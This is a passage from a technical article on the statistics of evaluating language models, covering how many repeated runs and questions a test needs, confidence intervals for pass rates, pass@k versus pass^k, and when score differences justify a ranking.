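No published study seems to have measured a small model's total score on separate right-or-wrong questions over many random question orders, or over exactly six, so the 4 points assumed here are only an illustration. Xie and Alanwar came close by testing nine orders of each batch, but their small models graded other people's texts.

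Two older studies each tested OpenAI's chat models with 100 random orders. *OverPrompt* used ten inputs per dataset and got the same accuracy every time. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a 44-item personality questionnaire in the original order, one fixed shuffle and 100 random shuffles. It found no significant difference between the average scores and concluded that item order doesn't affect the results. But equal averages don't rule out an effect, because if some orders raised a score and others lowered it by the same amount, the average over 100 shuffles would still match the original order. The effect would appear in the standard deviation, which would be larger with random orders than with a fixed one.

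## How many repetitions does a pass rate need?

When each question has its own call, order no longer matters much, and repetitions mainly serve to average out the noise in the answers. Estimating the pass rate on a single question takes far more repetitions than estimating the whole score.

### One question asked n times

Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability p, and the tester asks it n times in separate calls. Each mark has a variance of p(1 − p), as in the earlier calculation for a whole run, so the average of n independent marks has a standard error of

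√(p(1 − p) / n).

To keep the 95% interval within a distance d on either side, the tester needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

For p = 0.5 and d = 10 percentage points, the required number of repetitions is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 96. Halving d quadruples that number.

| Success probability | ±10 points | ±5 points | ±3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96 | 385 | 1,068 |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 81 | 323 | 897 |
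| 0.9 or 0.1 | 35 | 139 | 385 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 4 | 16 | 43 |

The number of repetitions needed falls as the pass rate p nears 0 or 1, but the tester doesn't know p in advance, so the safe choice is to plan for p = 0.5.

The bottom row isn't a usable plan, though, because four passes aren't enough to distinguish a model with a success probability of 0.99 from one with a probability of 0.8. The first passes all four runs 96% of the time, but the second also does so 41% of the time.

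### Intervals for a few repetitions

The simple normal interval uses the observed pass rate in place of p. For 7 passes in 10, it runs from 42% to 98%. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, calculated how often such intervals contain the true value, averaged over all success probabilities from 0 to 1. The nominal 95% interval contained it only 82% of the time with 15 trials and 64% with five.

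The Wilson interval contains every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from that p and not from the observed rate. Writing r for the observed rate and z for 1.96, its limits are

(r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

For 7 passes in 10, this is (0.892 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or 40% to 89%.

The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. If the model passes c of n runs, the lower limit is the true pass rate at which c or more passes would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the rate at which c or fewer would. In a spreadsheet, the limits are BETA.INV(0.025, c, n−c+1) and BETA.INV(0.975, c+1, n−c). For 7 passes in 10 runs, they are 35% and 93%.

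| Passes in 10 | Simple normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 42% to 98% | 40% to 89% | 35% to 93% |
| 9 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% | 55% to 99.7% |
| 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 69% to 100% |

NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page of its statistics handbook, recommends the Wilson method for almost any number of trials and describes the exact method for very small samples or very few failures. Agresti and Coull found that exact intervals are wider than necessary. At 15 trials, exact intervals had an average coverage of 98%, compared with 95.3% for Wilson intervals.

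The Wilson interval's coverage can fall well below 95% when the success probability is near 0 or 1. With ten trials and a success probability just above 98.2%, coverage drops to about 83.5%, because the model fails at least once in about one study in six, and the interval's upper limit is then no higher than 98.2%. Clopper–Pearson coverage never falls below 95%, so it is the safer choice for a claim that a model almost never fails.

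### Runs without a failure

At 10 passes out of 10, the simple interval has zero width, which would mean that ten answers had proved the model infallible. If the true failure rate were 26%, the model would still pass ten times in a row 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ten clean runs therefore only rule out failure rates above 26%, at one-sided 95% confidence. For n clean runs, the limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

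*evalpower*, a small Python library for this kind of calculation, gives 17% for 16 clean runs. Rearranging the formula gives the number of clean runs needed to support a required success rate.

- At least 90% success: 29 runs.
- At least 95%: 59 runs.
- At least 99%: 299 runs.

When a model passes every run over a large number of runs, dividing 3 by that number closely approximates the 95% upper limit on its failure rate. With only seven runs, this overstates the limit by about 8 percentage points.

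The same numbers apply to finding rare failures. If a model fails 5% of the time, 59 runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it fails 25% of the time, 11 runs are enough. Once one run has failed, supporting a 95% success rate takes 93 runs in total instead of 59.

Real tests often use far fewer runs than this. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) counted the runs in which AI agents did damage while using software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Many tasks had no damage in 8 or 16 runs, but the two-sided exact intervals for the damage rate still reached 36.9% for 8 runs and 20.6% for 16.

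### Twenty questions asked ten times each

On the fixed-test reading, the 20-question test needs far fewer repetitions. With R repetitions of each question, the standard error of the score is √(0.10 / (20 × R)). With ten repetitions, it is the 2.2 points found earlier, so the 95% interval is plus or minus 4.4 points. By comparison, the pass rate of a single coin-flip question asked ten times has a standard error of 16 points.

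The score is known much more precisely, for two reasons. It averages 200 answers, so errors on different questions partly cancel, and 12 of the 20 questions always get the same mark, so they add no noise. Treating all 200 answers as flips of one fair coin would give a standard error of 3.5 points. That overstates the error, because 0.15 of the 0.25 variance it assumes comes from differences in difficulty between questions, which stay fixed when the same questions are repeated.

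Two repetitions of each question are enough to get the score within 10 points, eight to get within 5, and 22 to get within 3. Eight repetitions produce 160 answers in total, whereas getting within 5 points on a single question that the model answers correctly half the time takes 385.

A small coding model shows the same pattern. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), it attempted 128 tasks eight times each, in two sessions of four. It never solved 83 tasks and always solved 10, so only 35 had mixed results. Treating all 512 attempts in a session as independent and equally likely to succeed gives a standard deviation of 1.75 points for the session's pass rate. Counting only the variation within tasks gives 1.01 points. The two sessions' pass rates differed by 1.17 points, which fits the smaller figure, but a single comparison can't rule out the larger one.

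For a claim about new tasks, the pooled formula errs in the other direction and gives intervals that are too narrow, because it counts every attempt as independent. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) used 15 tasks with five repetitions each. Its pooled intervals were typically about 1.5 times narrower than those that treated the task as the unit.

Two runs are enough for a first estimate of the within-question variance. If a model passes a question with probability p, its marks on two runs differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the share of differing marks estimates the average of p(1 − p). *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer's interface, ran GPT-5 mini twice on 278 tasks. The model scored 52.5% both times, although the result changed on 17.3% of the tasks. Half of that share is 0.087, which implies a standard error of 1.8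 points for one run, so the identical totals were partly luck.

On a 20-question test, this estimate is rough because it depends on about four changed marks. Ten repetitions are also too few to judge individual questions. A tester who wants to know whether the model answers question 7 reliably has to choose the number of repetitions based on that question alone.

### The mean, pass@k and pass^k

The mean pass rate is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the questions. Two other measures describe what happens over k attempts at each question. Pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For one question they are

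pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

In the 20-question test with k = 5, a coin-flip question has a pass@5 of 31/32 and a pass^5 of 1/32. Adding the six questions the model always gets right gives

- pass@5: (6 + 8 × 31/32) / 20 = 69%
- mean pass rate: 50%
- pass^5: (6 + 8 × 1/32) / 20 = 31%

Pass@k suits tasks where something can pick out a correct attempt, such as coding tasks with automatic tests. Without such a check, it can greatly overstate a model's ability. Random guessing among four options, for example, has a pass@5 of 76%. Pass^k suits work that has to be right every time. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced it for agents in roles such as customer service. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of programming agents, reports pass^5 and leaves out pass@k on the grounds that engineers want an agent that works when asked. The mean is the right measure for someone who asks once, accepts the answer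 and can tolerate a known share of mistakes.

The choice of metric can change which model looks best. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times with each model. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.9%, but its pass^20 was 17.6%, compared with 47.5% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on the mean and second on pass^20.

Both measures need at least k repetitions of each question, and more are better. If c of n attempts pass, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only passes:

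C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For pass@k, it is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). With 7 passes in 10, pass^5 comes to 21/252, or 8%.

Raising the observed rate to the fifth power gives 17% instead, but this shortcut overestimates pass^5 on average. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly and is asked it ten times, the shortcut gives 6.7% on average, while the true pass^5 is 3.1%. The corresponding shortcut for pass@k gives an underestimate on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed when it gave the unbiased formula.

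How many repetitions pass^k needs beyond that minimum depends on the questions. In the 20-question test, five repetitions give pass^5 a standard error of 2.5 points, slightly less than the mean's 3.2, because the eight coin-flip questions almost never pass all five times. If those eight questions had success probabilities of 0.9 instead, the standard error would be 1.9 points for the mean and 7.0 for pass^5. Near p = 0.9, a small error in p becomes more than three times as large in p⁵, so pass^5 would need about 11 times as many repetitions to match the mean's precision. Pass@5 has the same problem when success probabilities are near 0.1.

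*Bank-World* (2026), a test on banking tasks, points out that these figures describe future attempts only if the attempts are independent and the conditions stay the same. Attempts are not independent if the tester leaves the first answer in the context before asking again.

### The Beta posterior

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose a Bayesian alternative. The method starts with a prior, which is a distribution of beliefs about each success probability, and updates it with the results to get the posterior. Their default prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After c passes in n attempts, the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters c + 1 and n − c + 1, and its mean is (c + 1) / (n + 2). For 7 passes in 10, the mean is 67%, and the central 95% of the posterior runs from 39% to 89%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. For 10 passes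 in 10, the mean is 92%, compared with a raw pass rate of 100%.

For a whole test, the method averages the posterior means m of the N questions. The variance of that average is the sum of m(1 − m) over the questions, divided by N²(n + 3). For partial marks, the method uses a Dirichlet distribution instead of a Beta.

If every model has the same number of repetitions, ranking by the posterior mean gives the same order as ranking by the plain average. So the method's main benefit is that it measures uncertainty.

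The uniform prior can mislead on a short test with a high score. Treating 20 success probabilities as independent and uniform assumes beforehand that the test score is close to 50%, with a standard deviation of only 6.5 points. Suppose a model always gets 19 of the 20 questions right and always gets the other one wrong. After ten repetitions its average is 95%, which is also its true score. The posterior mean is 87.5%, with a 95% interval from about 84% to 91%, which excludes the true score. Hariri and colleagues also put an interval around the plain average by multiplying the posterior standard deviation by (n + 2) / n. Here that interval is 91% to 99%, which seems the better choice for a small test.

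A prior can also come from an earlier version of the same model. In simulations with updated models, adding up to four old trials per question improved rankings based on only a few new trials. Adding eight or 16 old trials improved the ranking at first but later hurt it.

### How quickly rankings settle

Hariri and colleagues first tested the method on 11 invented models, each a set of 30 biased coins standing for 30 questions. Two of these models had true average scores of 60.8% and 62.1%. After 80 trials of every question, the better one scored higher 84% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence in their order took 199 trials, or 5,970 answers per model.

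They then ran real models 80 times on four sets of 30 competition problems, at temperature 0.6. For 11 model configurations, they measured how many trials the ranking took to reach its final order and stay there. Ranking by the average took a mean of 44 trials on HMMT 2025 and 27 on BrUMO 2025, while the best of the pass@k rankings took about 70 and 49. On AIME 2025, the order sometimes failed to settle within 80 trials, even when ranking by the average.

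The ranking was roughly correct much sooner. After ten trials, its agreement with the final ranking was above 0.9 on all four sets, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Most of the remaining trials served to separate models with nearly equal scores. With 20 models, some resampled sequences of trials on every set never reached a stable order.

The final ranking was estimated from the same 80 trials, so a settled ranking wasn't necessarily the true one. It was also based on average accuracy, which puts pass@k at a disadvantage. A model can deserve a different place on pass@k, as the results for Kimi-K3 show, but that difference would be counted as an error. The experiments are good evidence for ranking models by average accuracy when that is what matters, but they don't show that pass@k is wrong for people who can check several attempts.

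### Stopping when the result looks good

All these calculations assume that the tester chose the number of repetitions in advance. Suppose instead that a tester keeps asking a question the model passes half the time, and stops as soon as passes outnumber failures or after ten attempts. In half of cases, the first answer passes and the tester reports 100%. In another eighth, the tester stops after three answers with two passes. Overall, the tester stops with more passes than failures 75% of the time, and the average reported pass rate is 74%.

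Repeating runs until the interval looks convincing causes a similar problem. If a tester calculates an ordinary 95% interval after each of ten runs, at least one of the ten will miss the true score in about 19% of studies. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, explain that an ordinary interval's guarantee holds only if the number of questions is fixed beforehand.

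Extending a test after a failure makes it easier to pass, even when the extension seems reasonable. Suppose a tester plans 59 clean runs to support a 95% success rate, sees one failure and continues to 93 runs. The model then has two chances to pass. If its true success rate is exactly 95%, it passes one of the two checks 7.5% of the time instead of at most 5%.

One remedy is group sequential testing, a method from clinical trials that Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) use in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*. The tester fixes the number of looks at the results in advance and uses a stricter limit at every look to keep the overall error rate at 5%. With ten equally spaced looks, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to about 2.56. After ten runs of the 20-question test, the interval would be plus or minus 5.7 points instead of 4.4. The wider interval allows the tester to stop early for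 any reason, such as a score clearly above a required level or little hope of reaching it. The method assumes independent observations and roughly normal averages, and the second assumption is doubtful after one run of 20 questions.

Hsu and Shekhar use confidence sequences, so the tester doesn't have to plan when to check the results. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each answer, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The tester can stop after any answer, but the intervals have to be wider than ordinary ones to allow for the repeated checks.

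Stopping when the interval is narrow enough is less risky than stopping when the score is good, because the tester isn't waiting for a particular result. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that does this with Bayesian intervals. On nine tests planned with about 200 items and ten repetitions each, it would have cut the number of attempts by 57% to 97% and changed no score by more than 2.2 points. The tool requires questions in random order, since stopping partway through a list sorted from easy to hard would leave out the hard ones. It is also slower to stop when the estimated pass rate is below 1%, because a rare success may not have appeared yet. The simple normal interval would be a very poor choice for such a rule, because its width is already zero if the first two attempts both pass.

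Pilditch justifies the approach on the grounds that a Bayesian posterior depends on the data and the prior but not on why data collection stopped. That is true, but it doesn't guarantee that 95% intervals will contain the true value in 95% of studies for every model. In one of Pilditch's simulations, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time.

Early stopping saves the most when tests are long and calls are expensive. Ten runs of a 20-question test take only 200 short calls, so the tester can set the number of runs beforehand and finish them all.

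## Is it better to add repetitions or questions?

Only repetitions help if the tester wants to know a model's score on a fixed test, because adding questions would change the test. If the tester wants to know how the model would do on new questions, adding either repetitions or questions helps, but more repetitions soon make little difference.

### Two sources of error

Suppose the tester draws N questions at random from all questions of some kind and asks each one R times in separate calls. Let m be the model's average success probability over all such questions. The pass rate on a single question can differ from m for two reasons. The question may be easier or harder than average, and the between-question variance measures how much p_i varies in this way. The R answers may also be lucky or unlucky, which adds the within-question variance divided by R. The score averages N of these pass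 rates, so its variance is

(between-question variance + within-question variance ÷ R) ÷ N.

Adding questions reduces both parts, while adding repetitions reduces only the second.

The within-question and between-question variances add up to m(1 − m). The within-question variance is the average of p_i minus the average of p_i², and the between-question variance is the average of p_i² minus m². Adding them cancels the p_i² terms and leaves m − m², because the average of p_i is m. For a model that scores 50%, the sum is always 0.25, so the larger one component is, the smaller the other must be.

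In the 20-question test, the within-question variance is 0.10, so the between-question variance is 0.15. The standard error on the new-questions reading is then:

- One run: √((0.15 + 0.10) / 20) = 11.2 points.
- Ten runs: √((0.15 + 0.01) / 20) = 8.9 points.
- Unlimited runs: √(0.15 / 20) = 8.7 points.

After ten runs, the standard error is 8.9 points, compared with 2.2 if the test questions are treated as fixed, so the 95% interval is plus or minus 17.5 points instead of 4.4.

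### Why 200 answers aren't worth 200 questions

Although the pooled standard error of 3.5 points was too large for the fixed test, it is too small for new questions because the ten answers to each question all depend on that question's difficulty. It would be correct for 200 different questions with one answer each.

The intraclass correlation shows how far the pooled figure is off. It is the between-question variance as a share of the total, here 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6, and it equals the correlation between two answers to the same question. For new questions, pooling understates the variance by a factor of

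1 + (R − 1) × intraclass correlation = 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4.

The 200 answers therefore say as much about new questions as 200 / 6.4, or about 31, questions with one answer each.

Even unlimited repetition can't raise that number much further. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, define a variance ceiling, the largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance of a score:

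1 + within-question variance ÷ between-question variance.

Here it is 1 + 0.10 / 0.15 = 1.67. Repeating the 20 questions without limit would give a score about as precise as asking 1.67 × 20, or about 33, different questions once each.

### The ceiling on 99 programming problems

Zhou and colleagues measured the ceiling for 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website. Each model attempted every problem five times with each of two prompts, at temperature 0.3 where its provider allowed it. These seem to be the same runs as in the programming study that tairc describes. The summary figures exclude two models whose settings were inconsistent or beyond the researchers' control.

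The median ceiling was 1.34, so unlimited repetition could narrow the median model's interval by only 14%. The possible reduction ranged from 2% for Qwen-Turbo to 23% for Gemini 3 Flash. For the median model, adding 34 problems with one attempt each would have improved precision as much as repeating the original 99 without limit.

Pooled intervals were too wide or too narrow by a factor of about two. For GPT-4.1, pooling all 495 answers to one prompt gave an interval 8.6 points wide, but it should have been about 4 points wide for these 99 problems and 18 for new ones. Zhou and colleagues also simulated data resembling three of the models. The pooled 95% intervals contained the true average for new problems in only 60% to 72% of the simulations.

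The ceilings were low because the models usually got the same result each time they tried a problem. On average, they passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. A low temperature makes this more likely, and so does a test with many very easy and very hard problems. Zhou and colleagues warn that their figures apply only to this benchmark and temperature. One of the excluded models, o4-mini, doesn't let users set the temperature, and its ceiling with the shorter prompt was 2.11.

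### Small models at higher temperatures

Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, derive the same variance formula and apply it to answers sampled at temperature 0.7. Three small models and one large one answered every question in four benchmarks 50 times, writing out their reasoning before each answer. The paper's standard errors show how much narrower the new-questions interval is with 50 answers per question than with one.

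| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Ministral 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 14% | 20% | 33% | 8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 30% | 21% | 26% | 23% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 23% | 16% | 23% | 17% |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 39% | 46% | 50% | 22% |

The 14% from the programming study is therefore a poor estimate for small models at this temperature. On MuSR, repetition could halve the width of Ministral's interval. Temperature probably explains part of the difference. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.4 to 1.0 on two of the benchmarks, more of the 8-billion-parameter Llama's success probabilities moved away from 0 and 1, while the 70-billion-parameter version changed less.

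Another reported result looks faulty. The best and worst of Llama 3.1 8B's 50 runs on GSM8K differed by 18.6 points. If answers to the 1,319 questions were independent, the gap should be about 3 points, as it was for Ministral. A single bad run would explain the larger gap and would hardly affect the table.

Wang's published data cover many more small models. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 short programming problems, most models answered each problem about 1,100 times, which gives quite precise estimates of the components for these problems. The next table converts some of these components into standard errors for a test of 20 similar problems.

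| Model | Score | Standard error, one run | Standard error, unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 61% | 10.9 points | 10.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 70% | 10.3 points | 9.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 11.1 points | 8.8 points |
| Ministral 8B | 40% | 11.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 47% | 11.2 points | 6.5 points |

The components for Llama 3.1 8B are about 0.15 between questions and 0.09 within them, very close to those of the invented test. Across the 31 small models in the data, the median ceiling is about 2, so repetition can narrow the interval by at most 29% for a model at the median. That limit is close to zero for some models and above 40% for others.

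Model size doesn't explain these differences well. Gemma 3 27B was about as steady as the 4-billion-parameter version, while repetition could be as useful for a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Distilled models learn from the output of a stronger model, and Wang observes that their success probabilities tend to be less extreme than those of other models with the same score.

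On some other benchmarks in the data, the scores of Llama models hardly varied. Wang suspects faulty settings in the software that ran them, so those figures are not good evidence that Llama models are stable.

A tester without repeated runs can start from Wang's approximation, in which the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters m and 1 − m. The two components are then equal, so the ceiling is exactly 2 at any score. This matches the median for the small models on HumanEval+, but the range around that median is too wide for the approximation to replace a measurement.

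Wang finds that re-answering usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, but this finding concerns the difference between two models' scores. If a question is hard for both models, its difficulty largely cancels out of the difference, whereas it remains in the score of a single model. The finding therefore doesn't necessarily favour repetition more strongly than these figures do when only one model is being scored.

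Lowering the temperature doesn't avoid the problem either. Wang compared temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. The total noise was about the same, but most of it came from the choice of questions at 0.2 and from re-answering at 0.8. Scores may vary less between runs at a low temperature, but a single run doesn't estimate performance on new questions more precisely unless m(1 − m) has changed. Repeating the run also removes less noise at a low temperature, because less of it comes from re-answering.

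### When a question costs more than an answer

If good questions take no effort to get, the tester should ask as many as possible, once each. For a fixed number of answers, every repetition takes the place of a new question, which would have reduced both parts of the variance. But someone usually has to write the questions for a homemade test and check the answers.

Suppose a new question costs c_q and each answer costs c_a. With N questions and R repetitions, the total cost is N × (c_q + R × c_a). For a fixed budget, the variance of the score is then proportional to

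(between + within ÷ R) × (c_q + R × c_a).

When this is multiplied out, only two terms depend on R. One is between × c_a × R, which grows with repetition because it leaves less money for questions. The other is within × c_q ÷ R, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the formula of Zhou and colleagues:

best R = √((within ÷ between) × (c_q ÷ c_a)).

For example, a tester might have four hours. Writing and checking a question takes 10 minutes, and generating and marking an answer takes 30 seconds, so a question takes as long as 20 answers. With components of 0.10 and 0.15, the best number of repetitions is √((0.10/0.15) × 20) = 3.7, or about four.

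| Repetitions | Questions that fit in four hours | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 10.7 points |
| 2 | 21 | 9.8 points |
| 4 | 20 | 9.4 points |
| 10 | 16 | 10.0 points |
| 20 | 12 | 11.4 points |

The exact number of repetitions matters little, since anything from two to ten gives a standard error within about 0.6 points of the lowest. No plan gives a precise estimate, because four hours isn't enough time to write many questions.

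The best number of repetitions, R, is lower when several models share the same questions, because the tester writes each question once but needs answers from every model. With five models, a question costs as much as four answers per model instead of 20, and the best R drops from 3.7 to 1.6. The best R is higher for a small model whose answers are more random. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's variance components, it would be about 6 for testing that model alone.

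*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested ways to allocate model calls when the questions already exist. Across 200 MMLU questions, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. One plan asked every question three times. Another used a small pilot to allocate the calls, adding questions first and then new wordings of the prompt once the questions ran out. With the same number of calls, the plan with three repetitions had 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the pilot-based plan.

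Some of that gap came from the new wordings, so it doesn't measure the benefit of extra questions alone. But it suggests that a tester who has run out of questions may gain more from rewording the prompt than from repeating it. Rewording makes sense if the score is meant to describe the model under any reasonable wording. If the model will always receive the same prompt, the tester should use that prompt.

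### A pilot of two or three runs

One run is enough to calculate the standard error for new questions, because the total variance depends only on the mean pass rate. Estimating how much of that variance repetition would remove takes more than one run, so Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three. They argue that, on their benchmark, measuring the variance components is a better reason to repeat runs than improving precision.

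Suppose the tester runs the 20-question test three times. The model gets seven questions right every time, seven wrong every time, three right twice and three right once. Its average score is 50%.

1. For each question, the tester calculates the observed pass rate r and then r(1 − r) × R / (R − 1). The last factor corrects for the small number of runs. Each of the six questions with mixed results gives 2/9 × 3/2 = 1/3, and the others give zero. The within-question variance is the average over all 20 questions, 6 × (1/3) / 20 = 0.10.
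2. The tester calculates the variance of the 20 observed pass rates, dividing by 19. This comes to 0.193. Part of it is sampling noise, so the tester subtracts the within-question variance divided by R, which is 0.033. The between-question variance is therefore about 0.16.
3. The ceiling is 1 + 0.10 / 0.16, or about 1.6, and the intraclass correlation is 0.16 / 0.26, or about 0.6.

The subtraction in step 2 matters even on long tests, because adding questions doesn't remove the bias. Wang estimated the between-question variance of the difference between two models from five answers per question. Without the subtraction, the estimate was still off by about 70% with 2,000 questions.

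The tester should also keep the mark for every question, not just the total for each run. In Wang's example of 100 coin-flip questions and five runs, estimating the noise from the five totals gave about 22 times the error of estimating it from the individual marks. When questions share a prompt or conversation, the tester still needs the run totals because the answers aren't independent.

A pilot on 20 questions gives only rough estimates. In the invented test, the estimate of the within-question variance, 0.10, has a standard error of about 0.035 with two runs and 0.02 with three. The ceiling is even less certain, because another 20 questions might have a different mix of difficulties. But the best R depends on the square root of the ratio, so if the ratio is wrong by a factor of two, R changes by a factor of only 1.4. If the estimated between-question variance is zero or negative, the questions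 may be about equally hard for the model, in which case repeating the whole test once more helps nearly as much as adding the same number of new questions.

If the score describes only these 20 questions, the tester adds repetitions until the standard error, √(within ÷ (N × R)), is small enough. If it describes all questions of this kind, the tester first calculates √(between ÷ N), the standard error that would remain after unlimited repetition. If that is too large, the tester has to add questions. With the original components of 0.15 between questions and 0.10 within them, an interval of plus or minus 10 points takes 96 questions with one answer each, 71 with three answers each, and at least 58 however many times each question is repeated.

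The new questions have to differ from the old ones. The variance formula assumes that questions are drawn independently, but Zhang and colleagues point out that questions from the same subject or source may not be independent. Ten arithmetic problems that differ only in their numbers might add little more than ten repetitions of one problem.

On a long fixed test, the second run doesn't have to include every question. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, using five recorded answers to each of 880 programming tasks. They took one answer to every task and a second to 220 randomly chosen tasks, then used the number of disagreements between first and second answers to set the width of the interval. Compared with picking 1,100 of the recorded answers at random, this gave narrower intervals for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of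 31%. Short tests benefit less. In a constructed example with 128 tasks and second answers to about a tenth of them, a related method gave intervals 31% wider than random picking, even though all the answers to each task agreed. With only 20 questions, it is simpler to repeat them all.

Repeated answers can also reveal mistakes in the test. Zhang and colleagues looked for GSM8K questions that Llama 3.1 70B almost always got wrong while mostly giving the same answer. They found 18, checked them by hand, and judged 44% to be mislabelled or ambiguous. In one question, two people each eat four apples a day for 30 days, and the answer key lists 150 apples instead of 240.

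## When does a difference in scores justify a ranking?

The difference between two models' scores is usually less certain than either score, because luck can raise one and lower the other. Testing both models on the same questions makes the difference more certain.

### One question, ten repetitions

Suppose two models each answer the same question ten times in separate calls, and their true success probabilities are 80% and 70%. The better model scores higher 60% of the time, the two tie 18% of the time, and the weaker model scores higher 22% of the time.

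A difference is significant at the 5% level if two equally good models would show a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time. With ten answers each, ten passes against five is significant under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, but ten against six is not. Two models with true pass rates of 80% and 70% will therefore rarely show a significant difference with so few answers.

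Power is the probability that a study finds a significant difference when a difference of a stated size really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The number of repetitions each model needs is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For these two models, n is 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290.

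Ranking two models correctly takes fewer repetitions than showing that they differ. With 100 repetitions each, the better model scores higher about 94% of the time, but the difference is often not statistically significant.

### Both models on the same questions

In a paired comparison, the tester subtracts one model's pass rate from the other's on each question and averages the differences. Suppose a second model also has a within-question variance of 0.10 on the 20-question test, and each model answers every question ten times.

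If the test questions are treated as fixed, only the sampling noise matters. The variance of the difference is (0.10 + 0.10) / (20 × 10) = 0.001, so its standard error is 3.2 points. An observed gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 × 3.2, or about 6 points. But if the true gap were that large, only half of studies would find it. For 80% power, the true gap must be 2.80 standard errors, or about 9 points. Detecting a 5-point gap with the same power takes about 32 repetitions of each question.

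If the ranking is meant to hold for new questions, the choice of questions matters too. Suppose both models have a between-question variance of 0.15, and their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.6 because questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. The covariance is then 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, and testing both models on the same questions subtracts twice that, or 0.18, from the per-question variance of the difference between them.

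- Paired: √((0.30 − 0.18 + 0.02) / 20) = 8.4 points.
- Unpaired: √((0.30 + 0.02) / 20) = 12.6 points.

The unpaired figure of 12.6 applies if each model gets its own 20 questions. A tester who gave both models the same questions but combined their separate standard errors would also get 12.6, which is too large in that case. The tester doesn't need to know the correlation, because the standard deviation of the 20 differences, divided by √20, already reflects it.

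Even with pairing, the true gap has to be about 23 points for an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 5-point gap would take about 440 questions with ten answers each.

Pairing helps about as much with real models as in this example. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks. For the median pair of models, an unpaired formula required 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. Across all pairs, the ratio ranged from 1.33 to 5.39.

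It is easy to underestimate the number of questions needed for a paired comparison when using some power calculators, because they give the number for an unpaired one. Kotawala shows that multiplying this number by 1 minus the correlation between the two models' marks gives half the right answer with three of the five tools and formulas tested. For models scoring 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the result is 515 questions instead of 1,028.

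### One run, and too many answers

If each model takes the test only once, McNemar's test compares them using only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models are equally good, each of these questions is equally likely to favour either one. On a short test, the exact version of McNemar's test needs at least six such questions, all favouring the same model, to reach significance at the 5% level, because 2 × 0.5⁶ is about 0.03. One run of 20 questions therefore can't show that a gap smaller than 30 points would hold on new questions.

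Pooling each model's 200 answers from ten repetitions makes the difference between two scores look too certain, just as it does a single score. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) warns of the same mistake. In the 20-question example, pooling gives a standard error of √(0.32 / 200), or 4.0 points, instead of 8.4. A tester who used the smaller figure for a claim about new questions would find a significant difference between two equally good models about 35% of the time instead of 5%.

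If the questions share a prompt, both models should get the same orderings, so the tester can compare them one ordering at a time. Six orderings gave an interval of plus or minus 8.5 points for one model, and the interval for the difference between two models could be as wide as plus or minus 12 points.

### Is the test long enough to separate the pair?

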